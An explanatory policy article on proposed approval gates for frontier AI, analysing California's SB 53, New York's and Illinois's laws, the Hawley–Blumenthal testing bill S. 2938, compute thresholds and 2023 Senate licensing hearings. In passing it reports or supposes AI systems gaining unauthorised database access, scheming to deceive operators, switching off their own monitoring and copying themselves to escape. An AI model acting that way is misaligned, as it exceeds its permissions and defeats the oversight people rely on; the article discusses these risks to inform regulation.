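# Proposals to require government or legislative approval before advanced AI is trained or released

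## Approval gates and the ways a legislature can give consent

An approval gate is a legal rule that forbids a step until a named body allows it. Since 2023, legislators and campaign groups in the United States, Britain and Canada have proposed such gates for advanced AI. A company could not train or release a new model, or in some versions build the data centre to run it, until a public authority had agreed. Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They differ considerably over whether an agency, a minister, a court or the legislature itself gives permission.

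People propose approval gates because they worry about harm on a scale that nobody could easily undo. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some of this is no longer hypothetical. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, cites models that have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. People who take these risks seriously still disagree about whether an approval gate is the right response.

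### What makes a rule a gate

Medicines are the familiar example of an approval gate. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from putting a new drug on the interstate market without an approval in effect. The company's application includes full reports of its investigations into whether the drug is safe and works, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed labelling. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, who in practice acts through the Food and Drug Administration, then has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless the two agree to a longer period.

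The company must produce the evidence. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market. The statute lists the grounds for refusal, and the Secretary must approve the drug if none of them applies. Permission is a licence when an agency gives it on conditions and can later withdraw it.

A duty to publish, unlike an approval gate, lets a developer release a model without waiting for an official's decision. SB 53 requires a developer to post a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model, so the developer can post the report and release the model at the same time. Duties to report incidents apply later, once something has gone wrong.

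Liability rules let the company decide whether to train or release a model, but make it pay if the model causes harm. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms, according to Lawfare. A legislature can also reduce liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill from February 2026, would free a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

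Filing duties are the easiest requirements to mistake for an approval gate. Under New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, from 1 January 2027 no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This sounds stricter than many of the bills that do contain gates, because it covers development as well as release. But the section lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people as items for the statement, with nothing about the safety of a model, and it gives the office that receives the statement no power to refuse a model. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for the rule, a full year of penalties is less than 0.1% of revenue.

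A participation requirement comes closer to an approval gate. The developer must submit to testing before release but does not have to achieve a particular result. Testing can delay a model and may embarrass the company, but nobody can block the release once testing is over. The main questions about any such clause are whether a named body can refuse the developer permission and what happens if that body does nothing.

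### Where a gate can stand

The earliest stage at which a government or legislature could require approval is the construction of the data centre that houses the chips. Regulators would not need to judge any particular model, and a construction site is hard to hide. However, the requirement would delay harmless computing as well as dangerous computing.

The next stage is training, the long computation that sets a model's numerical parameters, or weights. A gate at this stage acts before any dangerous ability exists, but the authority has no trained model to test. It can review only the developer's plans, its security and the amount of computation it intends to use. This is one reason bills use a compute threshold, the number of training operations, often 10^26, above which a law covers a model. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required developers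 to set up safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability before initial training began. Developers would have had to meet these preconditions but would not have needed to obtain permission, and SB 53 dropped the preconditions.

A company can use a finished model for its own coding and research well before any customer sees it. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a release gate that used this definition would not cover internal use. SB 53 addresses internal use separately by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. These risks include a model getting around its developer's oversight.

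Officials have the best evidence at release, when they can test the actual model. But by then the model is already on the developer's servers, where someone could steal or misuse it. If the developer publishes the weights, no later decision can recall the copies people have downloaded.

### What the legislature can do

Whoever drafts an approval gate also has to decide how much of the decision the legislature keeps. The legislature can have one of five roles, ordered here from weakest to strongest.

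In the weakest form of legislative consent, the legislature passes the statute and leaves individual approvals to others. Congress wrote the drug approval rule, for example, but does not vote on each drug. This form is weak in the sense that legislators have a small share of the decision, but the approval gate can still be very strict.

A legislature may also require reports. Under the amended text in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the responsible office must report every year from January 2028 to the governor, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers and the senior members of two technology committees. The report contains anonymised information on incidents and any changes to the law that the office recommends. The engrossed text of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a similar yearly report from January 2029. California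 Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Legislators may act on what they receive, but developers don't have to wait for them to review it before training or releasing a model.

The middle role gives legislators a required vote on parts of the scheme, such as a change to the compute threshold, while an agency or the developers themselves handle individual models. An earlier version of California's SB 53 had such a rule, but the final law omitted it. If the state's attorney general concluded that smaller developers, or ones well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he or she had to send the Legislature a proposal, but could not extend the definition of "large developer" to them without "authorization in subsequently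 enacted legislation". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, contrasts this with the European Union, where the European AI Office can designate a smaller model directly. It describes California's route as potentially much longer, "albeit more democratic".

Congress and Parliament both have standard forms for votes to give consent. When a joint resolution of approval is required, an action takes effect only if both houses of Congress pass the resolution and the president signs it. If Congress does not vote, the action does not take effect.

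With a joint resolution of disapproval, by contrast, the action goes ahead unless the resolution becomes law. The president can veto the resolution, so Congress will usually need a two-thirds vote in each house to stop something the president wants.

In Britain the same choice arises over regulations, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. Under the affirmative procedure, Parliament must vote to approve the regulations, normally in both houses. Under the negative procedure, they stand unless one of the houses votes against them, normally within 40 days. The choice of procedure mostly determines what happens when legislators do nothing, which is common, judging by the record of such votes.

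A legislature has a still stronger role when only a new law can lift a ban. This is a type of moratorium, a ban meant to last until a stated condition is met, in which no official can grant exceptions in the meantime. One example is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to the summary in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), it would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress enacts further legislation, part of which must ensure that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release. Congress would thus decide when construction could resume, but it would have a weaker role in product releases, because "the federal government", most likely meaning an agency, would decide on each product.

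In the strongest role, the legislature votes on each system. A developer would submit a model, an agency would presumably test it, and the developer could not release it until legislators approved it by name. Large private projects have needed similar approval before. In nineteenth-century Britain, for example, a railway company generally needed its own Act of Parliament to build a line. But a railway took years to build, while the leading AI developers release new models every few months.

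### The law in late 2026

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on frontier models, and none of these laws contains an approval gate. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three.

They share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, because a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious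 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Each company chooses its own risk thresholds, and the state can seek a penalty if the company breaks its framework.

These laws may cover fewer models than the debate about them suggests. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the 10^26 threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. An approval gate with the same threshold would have covered the same three.

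The laws differ in timing and in how much outside checking they add, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for filing; 1 January 2028 for framework and audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
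| Filing with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois law goes furthest because it is the first in the country to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the act but cannot block a model.

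California's SB 53 deliberately omits an approval gate. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for preferring disclosure to pre-deployment approvals, because the field still lacks agreed standards for dangerous behaviour. This is a serious difficulty for any gate, since an authority that must approve or refuse needs a standard to judge against. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the law secures only a disclosure of intentions, while adequate protection would need demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. It also notes that SB 1047 had contained prohibitions on deployment, which were politically unacceptable. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, with the most demanding bills failing and those closest to existing industry practice becoming law.

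No federal statute appears to fill the gap. As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's tracker lists one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent. The tracker is selective, so a law's absence from it proves little by itself. But CSIS also describes the states as acting "in the absence of a federal AI framework", and the executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for early government access to models. The executive did, however, use export controls that month to restrict access to two Anthropic models.

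Britain has no dedicated AI statute, and its general law does not seem to require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. In both countries, older product laws can still require approval for particular uses, for instance when a manufacturer builds AI into a medical device.

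## How to tell who decides under a bill, shown on the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

A bill can appear to give the government control over AI releases but leave every release decision to the company. Bills seldom state in one clause who decides, so the reader has to work it out from the definitions, penalties and final provisions. Six questions help with this.

1. **What act does the bill stop?** Building a data centre, training, internal use and release are different acts, and the definition of "deploy" often settles which of them the bill reaches.
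2. **What brings a model under the law?** This is usually a compute threshold, sometimes combined with the company's revenue.
3. **Who can say yes?** There has to be a named body that can also say no.
4. **What must that body find?** If the bill is silent, an official may be able to refuse for any reason, or may have no ground for refusing at all.
5. **What happens if nobody acts?** Silence can block a release or let it through.
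6. **Who can change the threshold or end the scheme?** This may be a different body from the one that deals with individual models.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is a short bill that answers each question, though not always clearly. Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025 for himself and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The two senators had proposed licensing in a 2023 framework, but this bill is about testing. Hawley said it would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Blumenthal wanted a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties.

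### The act it stops

The bill forbids anyone to deploy an "advanced artificial intelligence system" in interstate or foreign commerce unless the developer takes part in a Department of Energy testing programme and gives the Secretary of Energy the material he or she requests for it. That material can include the model's code, training data and weights.

Under S. 2938, to "deploy" a system is to release, sell or otherwise provide access to it outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing the weights. Internal use is not deployment, so a company could use a finished model for its own research for months without breaking the ban. The bill also does not require the separate reports on internal use that California's SB 53 does.

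The duty to cooperate seems to start earlier than the ban on release. It applies to every "covered" developer, including a company "taking steps to initiate a training run", and a company that breaches it faces a fine even if it has released nothing. The Secretary could therefore request details of a model still in training. A company might reply that the bill covers only a system that "was trained" above the threshold, and that no such system exists until the run passes it. Both readings have support in the text. A drafter who wants the bill to apply during training could avoid this dispute by covering any model that the developer *expects* to train above the threshold.

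The fine is at least $1 million per day of violation, with no upper limit. The minimum for one day equals the maximum penalty under SB 53, and the minimum for a year is $365 million. According to Biometric Update, this is high enough to stop companies from treating fines as a cost of doing business. That is certainly true of a small developer. For a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue, a full year of minimum fines would be about 1.2% of revenue, so the deterrent effect would depend heavily on how far the fine exceeded the minimum. The bill does not specify who would set the amount. Presumably a federal court would, in a case brought by the Justice Department.

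### The models it covers

The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the three state laws, it has no revenue test, so a university that trained such a model would have the same duties as Google.

The bill also leaves open whether fine-tuning counts towards the total. The state laws do count it, and developers now do much of their work after the first stage of training. However, the bill treats anyone who "owns" or "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer, so a company that downloaded a very large open-weight model, altered it and offered it to customers might have to join the programme itself.

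### Nobody has to say yes

Neither the Secretary nor anyone else approves a model under this bill, and no clause lets the department refuse one. The department tests the system, gives the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and develops "recommended" containment protocols and plans for reducing those risks.

If the tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen and that it tried to switch off its own monitoring, the department would have to include both findings in its report. But a developer that had cooperated fully could still release the model the next day without violating the bill. To stop the release, the government would need authority under another law, such as export controls.

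S. 2938 therefore requires participation, not approval. Unlike the drug statute, it has no grounds for refusal, so a model does not have to achieve any particular result. The two kinds of requirement are easy to confuse when a bill contains the words "no person may deploy". Biometric Update describes the bill's terms mostly accurately, but once refers to "pre-market approvals" inside an energy agency.

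The bill lists the "adverse AI incidents" that testers should look for. These include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its designers or operators. The list also includes a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The programme collects data on how likely such incidents are for a given system, but the bill sets no maximum acceptable likelihood.

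The bill's existing definitions would be a poor basis for an amendment requiring models to pass the tests. "Loss of control" covers any case where a system acts against its instructions, and current models do this in small ways all the time, so a ban on releasing any model that did so would probably ban them all. Harm to labour markets depends on how millions of people use a model, which testers can't observe in a laboratory. Broad definitions do little damage while the aim is to gather information, but a pass mark would require limits on the severity and likelihood of each risk.

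The department would still have some power to delay releases. A developer can release a model only while it is in compliance, which includes handing over what the Secretary requests. An official who disliked a model could keep requesting material. The bill limits requests to what is "necessary to carry out the program", but it sets no deadline for finishing a test and doesn't define when a developer has participated enough. A company that thought the requests excessive could release anyway and defend itself in court, risking $1 million or more a day, but most would probably wait. Drafters should set a time limit for testing unless they want to give the agency a veto, in which case it would be better to write the veto openly into the bill, with grounds for refusal and a right of appeal.

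Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has said that testing before release is "important, but it is not enough", and wants lawmakers to add reporting of harms that appear later. Biometric Update points out that S. 2938 lacks a standing system for such reporting. This is one area where the three state laws go further.

### What happens if nobody acts

The answer depends on who fails to act, and in two cases the text doesn't settle it.

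| What fails to happen | Result under S. 2938 |
| --- | --- |
| The developer does not take part, or withholds requested material | It may not release the model, and the fine runs daily |
| The department does not open the programme within the required 90 days | Unclear. The ban has no later starting date, so on a literal reading nobody could lawfully release a covered model |
| The department does not finish testing a model | Unclear. No clause makes the developer wait for results, but "participate" has no definition |
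| Congress does not vote on a new definition of covered systems | The threshold stays at 10^26 |
| Congress does not act on the department's plan for permanent oversight | The testing programme simply continues |
| Congress does not renew the programme | It ends seven years after enactment |

The 90-day gap could matter immediately, because the ban would take effect on the day the bill became law, when there would be no programme to join. The government would be unlikely to fine companies for not joining a programme that didn't exist, but a company about to release a model would want firmer assurance. The same doubt applies to models already on sale, because the bill's definition of "deploy" includes providing access. A clause that started the ban some months after the programme opened would solve both problems.

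The sunset clause creates a similar difficulty. It ends "the program" but does not repeal the ban on deploying without taking part in it. Read literally, the statute would then forbid every covered release, because nobody can take part in a programme that no longer exists. A court would most likely decide that the duty to take part had lapsed, but the clause should end the ban along with the programme.

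### What Congress keeps for itself

The Secretary may write a rule that redefines "advanced artificial intelligence system", but it takes effect only once "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law". The rule could change the compute threshold or replace it with a test of what models can do. The Secretary needs this approval to loosen the definition as well as to tighten it, and so could not unilaterally raise the threshold to spare a favoured company.

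Congress would also decide what comes after the testing programme. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, and must update it at least once a year. It must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, outline automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new agency or funding that oversight would require. If the department took the full 90 days to open the programme, the first version would draw on at most nine months of test results. In effect, the senators put off deciding on an approval gate until there was evidence on it, and Congress would then have to pass another Act to require a licence.

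Another part of the bill tasks the programme with developing options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. Biometric Update calls the nationalisation clause perhaps the most controversial in the bill. However, the clause only requires officials to work out options, and nothing in the bill would let the department take over a company.

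Finally, Congress decides whether to extend the programme beyond seven years. Legislators therefore vote on which models must enter testing and how long the programme lasts, but not on whether a particular model is released. The developer makes that decision after officials have examined the model and shared their findings.

### The threshold after Anthropic's disclosure

Congress's vote on the threshold is its main continuing power under the bill, so it matters whether the threshold picks out the right models. The case for using compute is that operations are easier to count than abilities are to measure, and models trained with more operations have tended to be more capable. A company can also estimate the number before training, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. When the senators introduced the bill, Biometric Update described 10^26 operations as a deliberately high bar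 that would capture only frontier-class models. It also warned that better algorithms could bring large gains in ability without a matching increase in compute, and that some dangerous systems might fall below the threshold.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from the post that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these set new performance records. Under S. 2938, Anthropic could have released all the models below 10^26 operations without submitting them for testing.

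A more generous way of counting would still exclude them. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the user who started it notes that Anthropic's figure already includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company.

Kaplan's data help to explain how a model can improve without a much larger training run. Developers first train a model to predict text, and measure its errors as "pretraining loss". They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on pretraining, but scored 137 against 149 for o3. CSIS counted GPT-4.5, but not o3, among the three models above 10^26, so a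 law with this threshold would have missed the higher-scoring model. The index is Anthropic's own and the tests did not all use the same settings, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss.

The threshold may still catch the very largest models. Anthropic's statement was about "most" Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, guesses that its biggest ones, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If that is right, the programme would cover each model that sets a new high in ability but miss many of the models just behind it. That gap matters, but it may be tolerable in a programme that exists to inform Congress. It would be more serious under an approval gate, because a developer could later reach the same dangerous ability with a smaller run and need no approval.

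More efficient training could quickly bring a model below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations without making it less capable. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the training methods that arrived in 2026 are three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, right at the threshold, and the next improvement would take it below. As a hypothetical illustration, if efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations when the bill became law would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. By the end of the programme's seven years, it would need less than a thousandth of the original amount.

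The department would also have trouble finding out which developers are above the threshold. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish says that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. Under S. 2938, a developer below the threshold doesn't have to report its total to anyone, so the department would mostly have to take a company's word that the law did not apply to it.

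### Why the gap would close slowly, and the case for leaving it to Congress

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has proposed 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish says that the 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules.

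If S. 2938 were law, the Secretary of Energy could not make that change alone. The Secretary would first need evidence that models below the threshold were dangerous, but the programme's own tests are for models above it. The department would then have to write the rule, most likely with a period for public comment, and send it to Congress. Both houses would have to vote to approve it, and the bill sets no deadline for them to do so. If either house did nothing, the threshold would stay where it was. If the bill instead used a joint resolution of disapproval, the new definition would take effect unless Congress passed a resolution to block it.

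The drafters evidently expected the threshold to become outdated, since the department's plan must include ways to account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". The department could therefore tell Congress every year that the threshold was more out of date, but it would have no power to change it.

Still, there are good reasons to keep the decision in Congress. The definition determines who has to hand over model weights on request and who faces a fine of $1 million a day, and people disagree about where to draw the line, partly for political reasons. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations on 30 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it could impose costs on smaller developers and so give better-funded laboratories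 an advantage, and that it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models.

Anthropic's figures, published four days later, weaken that last comparison, since some of the models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 operations. His point about costs doesn't depend on that comparison. McCandlish answers that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and would therefore have more models covered by the rules. This is partly a guess, since Anthropic can't see its competitors' data. An energy secretary has no special expertise in deciding how much cost small companies should bear for safety, and legislators regularly make that kind of choice.

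Requiring a vote by Congress also protects against a Secretary who wants to weaken the scheme, and it gives developers a stable rule when they plan a training run. But these arguments would still hold if Congress had to vote by a deadline. Because the number becomes less effective every year, the lack of a deadline looks like the weakest part of the bill's design.

Anthropic's proposal for pacing AI development combines evaluations of a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and the share of AI development that AI carries out. These measures are closer than compute to what legislators worry about. But replacing compute with measures like these would make an awkward legal trigger, because someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law required it to be tested.

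### The same programme in Senator Blackburn's draft

The testing programme reappeared in March 2026 in Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of a much larger bill, known as the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft runs to nearly 300 pages and also covers child safety, copyright, liability and data centres. Its sections 602 and 603 have the same headings as the sections of S. 2938 on the duty to participate and on the evaluation programme.

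The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, attacked these sections in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). It agrees that the federal government needs to be able to evaluate frontier models, but wants that work to stay with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's standards institute that tests models by voluntary agreement with developers. Blackburn's draft would establish CAISI in statute and then create a second programme at the Department of Energy, without explaining why both are needed. This objection has less force against S. 2938, which doesn't mention CAISI. Biometric Update, writing about that bill, gave reasons for choosing the Energy Department, which has experience of national security research and runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers.

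The Foundation for American Innovation also criticises the lack of money. Blackburn's draft would give the department 90 days to set up the programme and no additional funds, as would S. 2938. Companies would have to take part before releasing a model, so an understaffed programme would either delay releases or reduce participation to filling in a form.

A third objection is that the draft reopens a settled debate. In the foundation's view, the creation of CAISI decided the matter in favour of voluntary standards and against an "FDA for AI models". The comparison goes too far if it suggests that officials could reject a model after testing. The foundation itself says the draft would bar companies from deploying if they refused to hand over their material, which is a condition on cooperation, not on test results. Still, compulsory testing would be a large change, because under a voluntary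 scheme a company that expects bad results can decline, and the government then learns nothing about the model it most needs to examine.

The foundation's most serious argument is that a government copy of a model's weights gives foreign spies another place to steal them from. Weights can represent billions of dollars of research and fit on a thumb drive. The Department of Energy had 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in the SolarWinds breach of 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City site that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear components of American nuclear weapons. Classified testing could run on separate, better protected networks, so this record doesn't prove that weights would be stolen. But S. 2938 doesn't require the department to meet any security standard before it receives them. The bill also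 doesn't require developers to hand over weights in every case, since they are only among the things the Secretary may request. Officials could test a model on the developer's own machines, and a drafter could make that the normal procedure.

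## Licensing proposals in the Senate hearings of 2023

Two years before S. 2938, the same two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wanted to require companies that build advanced AI to hold a federal licence. They developed the idea in three hearings of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Blumenthal chaired with Hawley as its senior Republican. Nine witnesses testified at the hearings, which were held on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September 2023. Most accepted some form of licence or compulsory test, but they differed considerably on what it should involve.

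At the first hearing, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, raised licensing before any senator did (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and agreed that an agency should be able to take the licence away.

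### Licences for firms, models and uses

An agency can license a company, a model or a use, and the choice determines what the agency can stop. An agency that licenses companies may have to threaten a developer's whole business to keep one bad model off the market. An agency that licenses models has to judge every release. If the agency licenses uses, the same model may be legal in a classroom and illegal in a hospital, and nobody reviews what it could do elsewhere.

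| Witness | What would need permission | When | Who would decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Any "effort" above a set level of capability | Development and release | A new agency |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | A product for a very large public, such as 100 million people | Before wide deployment | An agency, with outside scientific reviewers |
| Christina Montgomery, IBM | Possibly some tools; she mainly wanted rules for high-risk uses | When a company puts AI to a particular use | Existing regulators |
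| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Each new and more powerful model, which would have to pass tests | Before public release | A new or existing agency |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | People and organisations | Not specified | A single national agency |
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | Not specified, though he supported licensing | Not specified; recall after release | A national agency |
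| Brad Smith, Microsoft | Advanced models and high-risk uses | Before the model or application becomes available | An independent agency, alongside existing regulators |
| William Dally, Nvidia | AI services in high-risk sectors, "when necessary" | Not specified | Presumably the regulators of each sector |
| Woodrow Hartzog, Boston University | Nothing; he wanted some practices banned outright | Not applicable | The legislature, by statute |

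Altman's word "effort" could mean a company, a project or a single model. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked him to define what the law would cover, he spoke of models. He said a compute threshold would be easiest, but he preferred one based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

Montgomery was the only witness in May to oppose a new agency. She wanted "precision regulation", with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses and no regulation of the technology itself. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Later Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised agency to monitor AI, and she answered, "Oh, absolutely." This softened her position but did not quite reverse it, because she went on to talk about giving Congress the skills and resources to regulate uses.

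Senator Mazie Hirono saw a problem with regulating AI by use. People can ask the same system for a joke or for material for an election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at uses has to tell the two apart after the model is already widely available. But she also couldn't picture a licensing scheme big enough for a technology with so many uses. Altman answered that he wanted licences for the much more powerful systems he expected as the field approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and not for the models of 2023.

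In September 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called a licensing regime "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not sufficient to address every harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep approving drugs instead of handing that job to an AI agency, so the FDA would have to learn to assess AI itself. *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, reports that Smith also wanted licences for cloud infrastructure providers, which would cover the companies that own the data centres, including Microsoft.

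Dally, whose company designs most of the chips used to train AI, accepted stricter licensing in dangerous sectors but saw no case for treating frontier models differently. He called uncontrollable general intelligence "science fiction, not reality", because people decide what a program's output connects to. Hartzog, a law professor, argued for going further. He described audits, assessments and certifications as necessary "half measures" that companies turn into box-checking, and he wanted lawmakers to ask first whether some systems, such as emotion recognition and predictive policing, should exist at all. He wanted the law to forbid these systems, so a licence allowing them under certain conditions would be too weak.

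### Before training or before release

Hawley asked the May witnesses about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Altman thought a fixed-length pause was the wrong approach. He said the important things were audits, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training".

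Taken literally, Altman's proposal would require approval before training. But the tests he described to Senator John Kennedy can only be run on a finished model. One would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and he wanted the tests done before deployment. His proposal therefore seems to have had two stages, a licence to develop a model and then tests before its release, although he never laid it out that way.

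Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, was more worried about deployment. He wanted a review like the FDA's, in which the company has to make a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the benefits outweigh the harms. Outside scientists would examine it, and the agency could recall a product later. A company might still release a system to one million or ten million people without the review, and problems might show up at that scale. A rule based on the number of users works for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but it would be hard to apply to a model that people can download, since the developer doesn't control how many use it.

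At the second hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), Amodei argued that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release. Third parties and government national security experts would run some of the tests. He did not use the word licence, but a mandatory test before release is a form of approval requirement. He had no preference between a new agency and an existing one, and cared mainly that restraints be in place by 2025 or 2026. Anthropic had studied whether AI could supply the missing knowledge for biological weapons, and Amodei expected a substantial risk of this within two to three years.

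Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, focused on who had access to powerful systems. He wanted licences for "people and organizations", with standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, and wanted the government to define which systems were dangerous enough to need careful evaluation before release. Russell supported licensing but put most emphasis on recalling systems that proved dangerous. If a system broke into other computers or helped terrorists build a weapon, regulators would order it off the market until its maker could show that it would never do so again. He thought the prospect of going out of business would force companies to understand their own products. A recall would do little, however, about a model whose weights were already public.

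### Who would decide, and the missing role for Congress

No senator or witness at the May or July hearing suggested that Congress itself should approve models, nor did anyone in the September opening statements. The two senators' framework does not call for a congressional vote either. Several speakers gave reasons for legislators to stay out of individual decisions. Graham wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Senator Peter Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology. Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said that the Senate was designed to slow things down.

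Bengio argued that nobody could know in 2023 what rules AI would need in one, two or three years, so a statute couldn't contain them all, but an agency could at least adapt.

These are good arguments against a vote on each model. They are less relevant to whether legislators should vote on the scope of the scheme, which the hearings barely discussed. Welch said that Congress would have to define and limit what an agency did, but he seems to have meant in the original statute. Altman told Ossoff that a compute threshold would have to change, and might need to be lowered as algorithms became more efficient. Nobody asked him whether the agency could lower it on its own. S. 2938 later made such a change subject to a vote of Congress.

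### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, clause by clause

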